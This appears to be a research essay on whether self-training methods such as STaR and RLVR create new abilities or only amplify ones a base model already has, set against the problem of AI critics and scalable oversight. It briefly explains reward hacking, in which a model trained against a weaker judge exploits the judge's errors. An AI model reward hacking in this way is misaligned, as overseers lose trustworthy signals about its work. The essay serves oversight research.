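# Does Self-Training Create New Oversight Ability or Surface Existing Skill?

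## The question and the terms it needs

Self-training means training an AI model on its own outputs to improve it. Developers use it mostly on large language models, which write text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. They apply it mostly to mathematics, programming and other work where some signal distinguishes good attempts from bad. Researchers disagree about whether self-training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

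A critic is a model that reads another model's work and says what is wrong with it. Suppose the work is a short program that should open files only inside a directory called /safedir. The program checks only whether a file's path begins with "/safedir", so it also opens files in a neighbouring directory called /safedir-old. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a flaw of this kind to illustrate what a critic does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic points out the flaw in 2 of 100 attempts before self-training and in 80 of 100 afterwards. The question is whether self-training gave the critic a new ability or brought out one it already had.

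The two early successes suggest that self-training did not create a new ability, since the model seems to have already had the knowledge of paths and directories that the comment requires. But for a programmer who runs the critic once, training turned a near-certain miss into a probable catch, and the programmer might reasonably call that a new ability.

The answer matters most to someone who wants the critic to check a model stronger than itself. McAleese and colleagues expected models soon to produce work that even experienced experts cannot reliably assess, and researchers in scalable oversight look for ways a weaker overseer can still supervise such models. If training only makes a critic repeat its occasional findings more often, the base model (the model before that training) limits which flaws the critic will ever catch. If training can add findings, that limit can move, which gives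 some reason to hope that overseers might outgrow the models they supervise. So far this is mainly a research question, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### The training loop

Self-training needs only a model that can generate samples and a mechanism that can score them, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) put it in *Beyond Human Data*. The loop samples several outputs, scores them, updates the model's parameters to make the high-scoring outputs more probable, and repeats with the updated model.

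One standard form of self-training is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). It starts with problems that have known answers and a handful of worked examples. For each problem, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The procedure discards attempts with wrong answers and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the remaining reasoning. The improved model then tries the problems again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to avoid overfitting, so each round helps the next by supplying better reasoning to train on.

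STaR makes no progress on problems the model never solves, because failed attempts leave nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues propose a remedy called rationalization, in which they show the model the correct answer, have it write reasoning that leads there, and train it on that reasoning as though the model had written it unaided.

The other standard form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards come from a second neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks answers. The program gives a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and a penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *Tulu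 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of STaR and related methods.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known run of this type. For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. A program scored them, for instance by checking a final number against the known answer or by running code against test cases. An output's weight in training was its reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only correctness counts, a group with 2 correct outputs out of 16 gives each correct one a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training then makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 fail and get the same reward, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question, which is also how STaR stalls.

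The two forms differ more in procedure than in principle. STaR collects a full round of attempts from a fixed model before training on them, while RLVR keeps sampling from a recent version of the model as it trains. STaR discards failed attempts, whereas DeepSeek's group scoring makes them less likely. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR's filter approximates a reinforcement learning gradient. When the score depends only on the final answer, both forms give full credit to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

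### Generators, verifiers, critics, judges and overseers

In the path-check example, the generator is the model that wrote the program. A verifier is anything that returns a verdict on the program, including another program, such as a set of tests. A critic has to describe what is wrong with the program.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained the same models as generators, verifiers and critics. The generator receives a question and returns an answer. The verifier receives a question and an answer and says yes or no to whether the answer contains a flaw. The critic receives the same pair and writes a criticism. One model can thus fill several roles and be good at only some of them. Saunders and colleagues were concerned about models that can tell a flawed answer from a sound one but cannot explain the flaw to a person.

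Critics can also report bugs that do not exist, as McAleese and colleagues warn. A critic that wrote "the path check is insecure" under every program would score 100 out of 100 in the opening example but be useless, so the rate at which a critic catches flaws means little without its rate of false alarms.

A judge is a model whose verdict is used either as the reward in another model's training or as the final decision on an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the first use, with a weaker model scoring a stronger model's answers. Such training risks reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without doing better work. DeepSeek-AI gave this risk as its reason for scoring reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a neural network.

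The overseer is the person or model that supervises another model's work, with or without help from critics. Much research on oversight is about the signals an overseer supplies during training. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer.

### Counting attempts

What a model can do depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. For a single problem the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then each fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

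pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.001, one attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time. The critic's p was 0.02 before training. At that rate, 80 attempts have an 80% chance of at least one catch, the same chance as a single attempt after training.

Over a set of problems, pass@k is the average of this quantity, and some problems can contribute much more than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming exercises that its model solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Given 100 attempts, the model is nearly certain to solve the two easier exercises, and its chance of solving the hardest rises from 0.5% to 39%. A large k therefore reveals differences on hard problems that barely affect pass@1.

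In practice nobody knows p and it has to come from a sample. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average, because the curve bends downward in p. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 19.1%, compared with 18.3% from the naive formula.

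Pass@k has two limitations as a measure of oversight ability. Using it assumes that something can recognise a success when it appears. A critic run 100 times on the flawed program might produce two correct comments and 98 others, and someone would have to pick out the two. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, and Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that many attempts will eventually produce right answers by accident when there are few possible answers. Ten coin tosses will give the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least once 99.9% of the time. Pass@k is therefore nearly useless for measuring a verifier, which only answers yes or no.

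### Elicitation, creation and the budget

Asking whether the base model could ever have shown an ability is too weak a test of whether training created it. At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability. Exceptions arise when developers cut off the least likely tokens during sampling. The same is true of a network with random parameters that has never processed a sentence. If it chose about evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write any given 200-token critique with a probability of about 1 in 10^1000. By this test, even the random network already has the ability, so training could never create one.

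Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a stricter notion based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget. Training counts as elicitation, which other researchers call surfacing or amplification, if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds behaviours from outside the set. Wu and colleagues quantify a related idea by adding up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question, since a right answer can be worded in many ways. They count the question as accessible if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold.

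Li and Liu picture the behaviours as a landscape. Ordinary sampling easily reaches those in "basins". Those in "tails" take many attempts, and the untrained critic's 2% belongs in this group. Those behind "barriers" require a run of unlikely intermediate steps. For example, if a behaviour needs ten steps in a row and each has a 10% chance, the chance of completing all ten is one in ten billion.

Whether training appears to create a behaviour or elicit it depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability p = 0.001 per attempt, and training makes the behaviour reliable. An evaluator who allows the base model 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and will probably conclude that training created the behaviour. One who allows 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing a success and calling the same result elicitation. A claim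 of creation is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. It should also include the sampling settings because, as Qu points out, these change what a model can reach too.

The right budget depends on the purpose. For the training loop, it is the number of attempts the loop makes, because the loop can reinforce only what it samples. In groups of 16, as in the DeepSeek run, a behavior at p = 0.001 turns up in about 1.6% of groups. For an overseer, it is the number of attempts someone is willing to run and sort through. p can also change during training, since progress on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones until the loop begins to sample successes.

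The distinction between surfacing a skill and creating one is numerically a matter of degree, since training raises a probability in both cases. It still has practical consequences, wherever exactly one draws the line. Self-training can reinforce a success that the model occasionally samples, but if the model never samples one, training requires something else, such as a hint, a sequence of easier problems or new information.

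A genuine success is also much stronger evidence than repeated failure, because it shows that the model could produce the behaviour. A critic that spots a flaw in 2% of attempts still has about a 13% chance of missing it 100 times in a row. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 independent attempts without a success show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below roughly 1 in 2,700.

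*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead distinguishes creation from elicitation by how much task-relevant information, in bits, training stores in the model's parameters. Teaching a new ability should take more information than bringing out a latent one. For example, developers might train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The model might never show the skill in a million ordinary attempts, yet training on a few examples could restore it. Restoring the skill would count as creation under the accessible-support definition but as elicitation under the information definition. Accessible support is the more direct measure for self-training, because the model trains on its own samples.

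### From solving to checking

STaR and RLVR, in the forms above, reward solutions, but an overseer needs to be good at checking them. Gains in solving may not carry over to checking, or the reverse. For example, a model could learn to always write the safe version of the path check, because programs that contain it pass their tests, and still produce no useful comment on the unsafe version.

Checking might also be easier than solving. McAleese and colleagues assume that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an output than to produce an ideal one, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak supervisor may give useful criticism without being able to solve or judge the full task. A critic could then be useful against a stronger generator.

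The question of whether training elicits an existing ability or creates a new one applies separately to solving problems and checking solutions. The answers could differ, partly because the training signals differ. A program can easily compare a final number with a known answer, but it is much harder to write one that decides whether a paragraph of criticism has identified a real flaw. The generator may also be improving through its own training loop, so a critic can get better at finding flaws and still fall behind the model it has to check.

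## How training shifts probability among behaviours a model already has

In the ideal case, training that rewards correct solutions multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward. A correct solution that the base model seldom produces can then become common, but one that is rare enough stays rare. Researchers have also compared trained and untrained models token by token, and found results that partly fit this description as well as effects it leaves out.

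### The reweighting formula

A single objective captures RLVR's reward for correct answers and its penalty for leaving the base model. For a given prompt, let p0(y) be the probability that the base model writes the response y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

average of R(y) − β × average of log(q(y) / p0(y))

where both averages run over responses drawn from q. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero if training changes nothing, and the number β sets the price of change.

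To find the best q, suppose that training has already reached it. Moving a sliver of probability from one response to another then cannot improve the total. An extra sliver on y changes the total at the rate

R(y) − β log(q(y) / p0(y)) − β

This rate must be the same for every response, or it would pay to move probability towards a response with a higher rate. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q(y) gives

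q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of the rewarded behaviour by e^10, or about 22,026, leaves the rest unchanged, and then divides everything by Z. A behaviour with a base probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 22.03, against 0.999 for everything else, so its new probability is 22.03 / 23.03, or about 96%. A behaviour that starts at one in a billion gets a weight of only 0.000022, against about 1 for everything else, so it ends up at about 0.002%.

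| Probability before training | Probability after ideal training (β = 0.1) | Chance of appearing in 16 attempts before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 1.6% |
| 10^-6 | 2.2% | 0.0016% |
| 10^-9 | 0.002% | 0.0000016% |

The top row matches the critic from the opening example, which found the flaw in 2 of 100 attempts.

The change can look abrupt. At β = 0.2, ideal training raises the behaviour that started at a probability of 0.001 to only about 13%, but at β = 0.1 it becomes the usual response. Li and Liu point out that a rare behaviour overtakes a common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of how many times more likely the common one was at the start. A sudden jump in a test score can therefore come from reweighting alone.

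Two correct responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Ideal training would therefore preserve the variety among a model's correct answers, but real training often doesn't. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) cites evidence that GRPO, the group-scoring method behind DeepSeek-R1, gives extra probability to responses that are already among the base model's most likely.

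### What the loop can sample

The formula uses the reward of every possible response, but a real training loop can reinforce only the responses it samples. As the last column of the table shows, a behaviour with probability 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16. Over a long run on many similar problems, that is often sufficient for training to reinforce it. The one-in-a-billion behaviour appears in about one group in 60 million.

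In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for 460 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of about 471,000 attempts. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given attempt would have had roughly a 1 in 2,100 chance of appearing at least once during the run.

Li and Liu sort training into four regimes, according to where the target behaviour starts in their landscape of basins, tails and barriers:

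- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The behaviour lies in a basin, and training makes it steadier. Keeping to a requested format is a typical case.
- **Tail reweighting.** The reward picks out the occasional successes in a tail, and training amplifies them. Li and Liu consider this regime especially easy to mistake for creation, because scores can rise so much.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Ordinary sampling almost never gets past the barrier, so something has to change how attempts come about, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or rewards for useful steps along the way.
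- **Unsupported.** The base model gives the behaviour no probability, so the formula has nothing to multiply. Progress requires new data, a different model or some other outside source.

Which regime applies depends on more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given examples, and if those examples come from a stronger source, it can add behaviours that the model would never have sampled. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify behaviours the model already had. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations. In the tail regime, the fairer comparison is with fine-tuning on successes that a verifier has selected from many samples.

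### Where the formula stops applying

With a weak penalty, the base model's probabilities barely constrain the ideal outcome. At β = 0.04, the formula raises the one-in-a-billion behaviour to about 99%, and with no penalty it puts all the probability on correct responses, however rare they were. STaR's filter pushes towards the same result, since a model that perfectly imitated its own correct attempts would never give a wrong answer. In such cases, the base model limits training mainly by determining which responses the loop can sample.

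Repeated rounds have a similar effect. If developers start each round from the last trained model and measure the penalty from that model, the factors multiply. Two rounds at β = 0.1 take the one-in-a-billion behaviour to about 33%, and a third takes it above 99.9%, again assuming that the loop finds it.

Over several rounds of self-training, progress on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones, because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. This is the main way that a process that reinforces only its own samples could still create a new ability.

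The view that training only shifts probability among behaviours a model already has fails when training uses outside information. Hints, tools and another model's worked solutions change which responses are available to reinforce. Training may still reweight those responses, but the base model's own probabilities no longer determine which ones are available.

### Which tokens change

The formula also predicts where in a response probabilities should change. At each point, ideal training multiplies the probability of every possible next token by the average of exp(R/β) over the base model's continuations from that token. A token gains probability if it leads to success more often than the others, but if all the plausible tokens leave the same chance of success, their multipliers are equal and nothing changes.

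Suppose, using invented numbers and β = 0.1, that the base model writes "Wait" 20% of the time and starts a new heading 80% of the time. It succeeds 1% of the time after "Wait" and 0.1% after the heading. Ideal training raises the probability of "Wait" to about 71%. A trained model should therefore differ from its base mostly at points where the choice affects the outcome, and there might be few such points.

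Several groups have found that reinforcement learning changes a model's top choice of token at few positions. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained model's top token differed from the base model's at about 1% to 4% of positions. The new choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average ranked about second. Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities.

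Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found much the same in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the company's open models, including a version trained with no KL penalty. Even without the penalty, next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions. Where they changed substantially, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. This suggests that a model trained without a penalty can stay near the base model in practice, although the formula does not require it to. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, so not all further training produces such sparse change.

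Researchers test whether these few changes matter by swapping tokens between the two models. Akgül and colleagues had both models always choose their most likely token, and inserted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This procedure reproduces the trained model's own text, so the accuracy necessarily matched exactly. The Qwen Pilot Team's test is more informative because the base model kept sampling its own tokens at all other positions. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, inserting the trained model's tokens at about 8% of positions raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, the level of the trained model. Putting base-model tokens back at about 10% of positions in the trained model's text removed the gain.

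### What a few borrowed tokens contribute

Zhang and colleagues examined which changes in the swap produce the gain. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with no supervised fine-tuning first. They then tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

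In the main test, the base and trained models both predict the next token from the text so far at every step. If their most likely tokens differ, the procedure uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 reached 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. The 95% interval for that share runs from 77% to 109%, so the recovery is large but its exact size is uncertain.

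All of these responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, so Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with that word and then let it generate the rest without further intervention.

| How the response came about | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
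| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Supplying the single word "Alright", which contains no mathematics, recovered about a third of the gain. That third looks very much like elicitation, since the word could not have taught the model to solve AIME problems. Adding a second word, to make "Alright, I", did not help further.

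The later choices contributed more, adding 5.2 percentage points with the same opening in place. Committing to a likely token instead of sampling accounts for only a small part of the benefit, as the third row of the table shows.

One AIME 2025 problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, one with 67 pairs and the other with 51, but (0, 0) belongs to both, so the correct answer is 117. The base model could find the families but never answered 117 in 16 attempts. The trained model answered correctly in 15 of 16 attempts, and the combined procedure in 10.

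In one of the combined responses, just after the text reached the total of 118, the base model's most likely next token opened a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". After "Wait", the response checked for overlap, and the base model wrote most of that check.

The benefit of training depended on choosing the right token for the particular text, not on pausing more often. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's text by rule, for example whenever it began a new heading straight after a formula, Pass@1 fell to 4.48%. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.26%. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than reflective words.

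These results are weaker evidence than the phrase "4% of tokens" might suggest. Each response contained about 250 borrowed tokens, and the trained model had read all the preceding text before supplying each one. An expert could similarly supply the central idea of a student's proof by changing one word in twenty-five. The borrowed tokens also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards and nearly doubled the average length of its responses.

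A solution can be beyond the base model's practical reach even if each of its tokens was among the base model's few most likely options. If a solution depended on 20 particular choices and the base model made each with probability 0.2, it would make all of them about once in 10^14 attempts. Other wordings might work too, so the chance of success could be far higher. Measuring that chance requires sampling the base model, and its 16 failures on the AIME problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%.

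### Sharpening the base model's own preferences

If training only surfaces existing skill, the same gain might be possible without any reward, by sampling the base model's likely responses more often. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. They raised the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1, usually 4, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This made responses that were already likely much more likely.

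Talwar and colleagues show that the reweighting formula yields exactly the power distribution if the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the base model's probability for the response. Comparing power sampling with RLVR therefore means comparing two reward signals, the base model's probability for a response and the correctness of its answer.

The common practice of lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, whereas power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole responses and so takes into account where each token can lead. Suppose a response can start with A, which has one possible ending, or B, which has three. The response starting with A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three starting with B has a probability of 0.2. With α = 2, lowering the temperature favours B, because B's total probability is 0.6 and 0.6² exceeds 0.4². Power sampling favours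 A, because 0.4² is 0.16 and three times 0.2² is only 0.12. Computing the exact distribution would require summing over all possible responses, so Karan and Du's sampler instead repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point and keeps or rejects each rewrite based largely on its probability under the base model.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO training on mathematics. On a set of programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO-trained model. Power sampling needed no further training or answer key, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

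Much of this gain comes from lowering the temperature, though. That alone raised the model's score on MATH500 to 69.0%, about two thirds of the way from the base model's score to GRPO's. Ordinary sampling therefore understated what the base model could do, and part of the apparent gain from training came from removing random mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on harder problems, with the same α. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.58% with power sampling, 10.00% with standard sampling and 16.67% when it always chose the most likely token. On AIME 2025, the scores were 13.75%, 9.58% and 13.33%. Power sampling thus recovered essentially none of the training gain beyond what always choosing the most likely token, a much simpler method, achieved. On MATH-500 it still helped, recovering 18% to 27% of the gain across three pairs of models. The standard sampling in these tests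 already used a lowered temperature, which may be one reason the recovery was smaller than in Karan and Du's comparison.

The sampler may have partly caused the failure on AIME. Under the 8,192-token limit, it raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Talwar and colleagues found that current samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that simply keeping the most likely candidates from a batch reproduces much of their benefit.

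They then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. This improved accuracy over low-temperature sampling only where the base model already suited the task reasonably well. A better sampler might therefore help somewhat, but matching the power distribution more closely did not reliably improve accuracy.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes that whether sharpening helps on a question depends on how the model's own scores for correct responses compare with its scores for wrong ones. Sharpening makes the model's most likely responses more frequent, whether they are correct or wrong. On the AIME problem about pairs, the base model's most common answer was 168, which it gave in 6 of 16 attempts.

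The token experiments therefore give some support to both views. Training alters few choices, and mostly in favour of tokens that the base model already ranked near the top, which fits the view that it surfaces existing skill. But the base model's preferences do not identify which of those choices to make. Zhang and colleagues found that its uncertainty predicts very well where training will change the next-token probabilities, but did not supply the right token to use there in any of the methods they tried. That information came from a reward based on correct answers.

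A base critic may have the right comment among its likely outputs without ranking it above plausible but false ones. Making the critic more decisive would not help in that case. Even if training only reweights existing outputs, it needs a signal that separates real flaws from invented ones, and the quality of that signal limits what training can bring out.

### Checking and backtracking before training

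Whether base models can already check their work matters especially for oversight. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied this by first grouping the sentences in trained models' reasoning into a small number of types, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they then looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would induce that kind of step when added during generation.

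They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the trained model determined which direction to add and when. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on mathematics problems, while intervening on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model worse, so the gain did not come from disturbance alone.

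For distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's worked solutions, the hybrid recovered only about 11% of the gap on average. Even with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap on MATH500 to a version trained by reinforcement learning but 15% of the gap to a distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that they failed to find the right directions.

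The conclusion about timing needs some care, because the hybrid consults the trained model throughout, and the learned directions come from fitting the trained model's tokens. Timing is also a broad category, since knowing when to check a total for double counting is hard to separate from realising that it may count something twice. Zhang and colleagues propose a helpful test, which would keep only the reflective replacements at the positions the trained model chose and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

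Base models also differ in how much checking they do before reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two open models of similar size, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

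Before training, Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviours. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level, even when the example solutions showed the behaviours but were all wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

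The experiment supports the reweighting account, and Gandhi and colleagues give a similar explanation, writing that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". It also shows that a base model can acquire behaviours it lacks. Llama acquired them from a small amount of text, and further pretraining on mathematical documents selected for the same behaviours also worked. But that text came from outside the self-training loop. Llama's training on its own attempts had not produced the behaviours, even though checking an answer in Countdown only requires comparing the result with a given target.

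## What repeated sampling shows about trained reasoners

Token replacement shows how few choices training has to change, but not whether the trained model can solve problems the base model can't. To test that, researchers have both models attempt the same problems hundreds or thousands of times and compare pass@k as k grows. If training only surfaces existing skill, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. In many experiments it has caught up and then overtaken the trained model, and researchers disagree about what this means.

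### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with a comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions of the same models that another group had trained by RLVR. The problems ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. Models had 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems.

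The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

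| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage, the share of problems solved within the full sampling budget, fell even on the training problems. On new problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

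Training did not always reduce coverage, and at 256 samples it often left coverage about the same. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that everything the trained models can do was already present in their base models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. The base model also assigned about the same probability to the trained model's solutions as to its own typical responses, although Yue and colleagues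 checked this on only two problems.

A model sampled many times can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, they checked questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 such problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

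Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@k well above the base model's at every tested k. The base model's size therefore did not limit the range of problems it could solve, and pass@k can detect when that range expands.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%.

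### Self-training with an exact checker

Mathematical reasoning is hard to check, and many self-improvement loops include a stronger model, so it is unclear where any new ability came from. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, avoided both problems with a small artificial task. The model sees two examples of a text before and after a transformation and must write a program that performs it. An interpreter runs the program on examples the model has not seen, so the check is exact and takes very little compute.

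A program can fit every visible example and still be wrong. Suppose the examples turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace" and "Ann Thornton" into "Thornton". A program that keeps everything after the space fits both, and so does one that keeps the last eight characters, but only the first works on "Alan Turing".

Strozzi used Qwen3-4B and a loop like STaR, which used an interpreter to keep only the programs that also worked on the hidden examples. The base model was a version of Qwen3-4B that Strozzi had already fine-tuned on simpler tasks of the same kind, so the results show what two rounds of self-training added to that version rather than to the original model. The test sets contained 200 easier and 200 harder tasks.

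| Model | Easier tasks, pass@8 | Easier tasks, pass@64 | Harder tasks, pass@8 | Harder tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

On the easier tasks, the base model gained 22 points when attempts increased from 8 to 64, while the trained model gained only 8.5. Strozzi repeated the whole training process four times, and every time the base model led at 64 attempts on both test sets, by 6 to 15 tasks.

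The gains also slowed. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. One would expect this slowdown if the model were running out of tasks within its reach, though two rounds are too few to establish a plateau.

More varied training data did not prevent the loss of coverage. The number of different working programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, but the trained model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning alone does not protect coverage either, because Strozzi's model was also fine-tuned, on its own programs.

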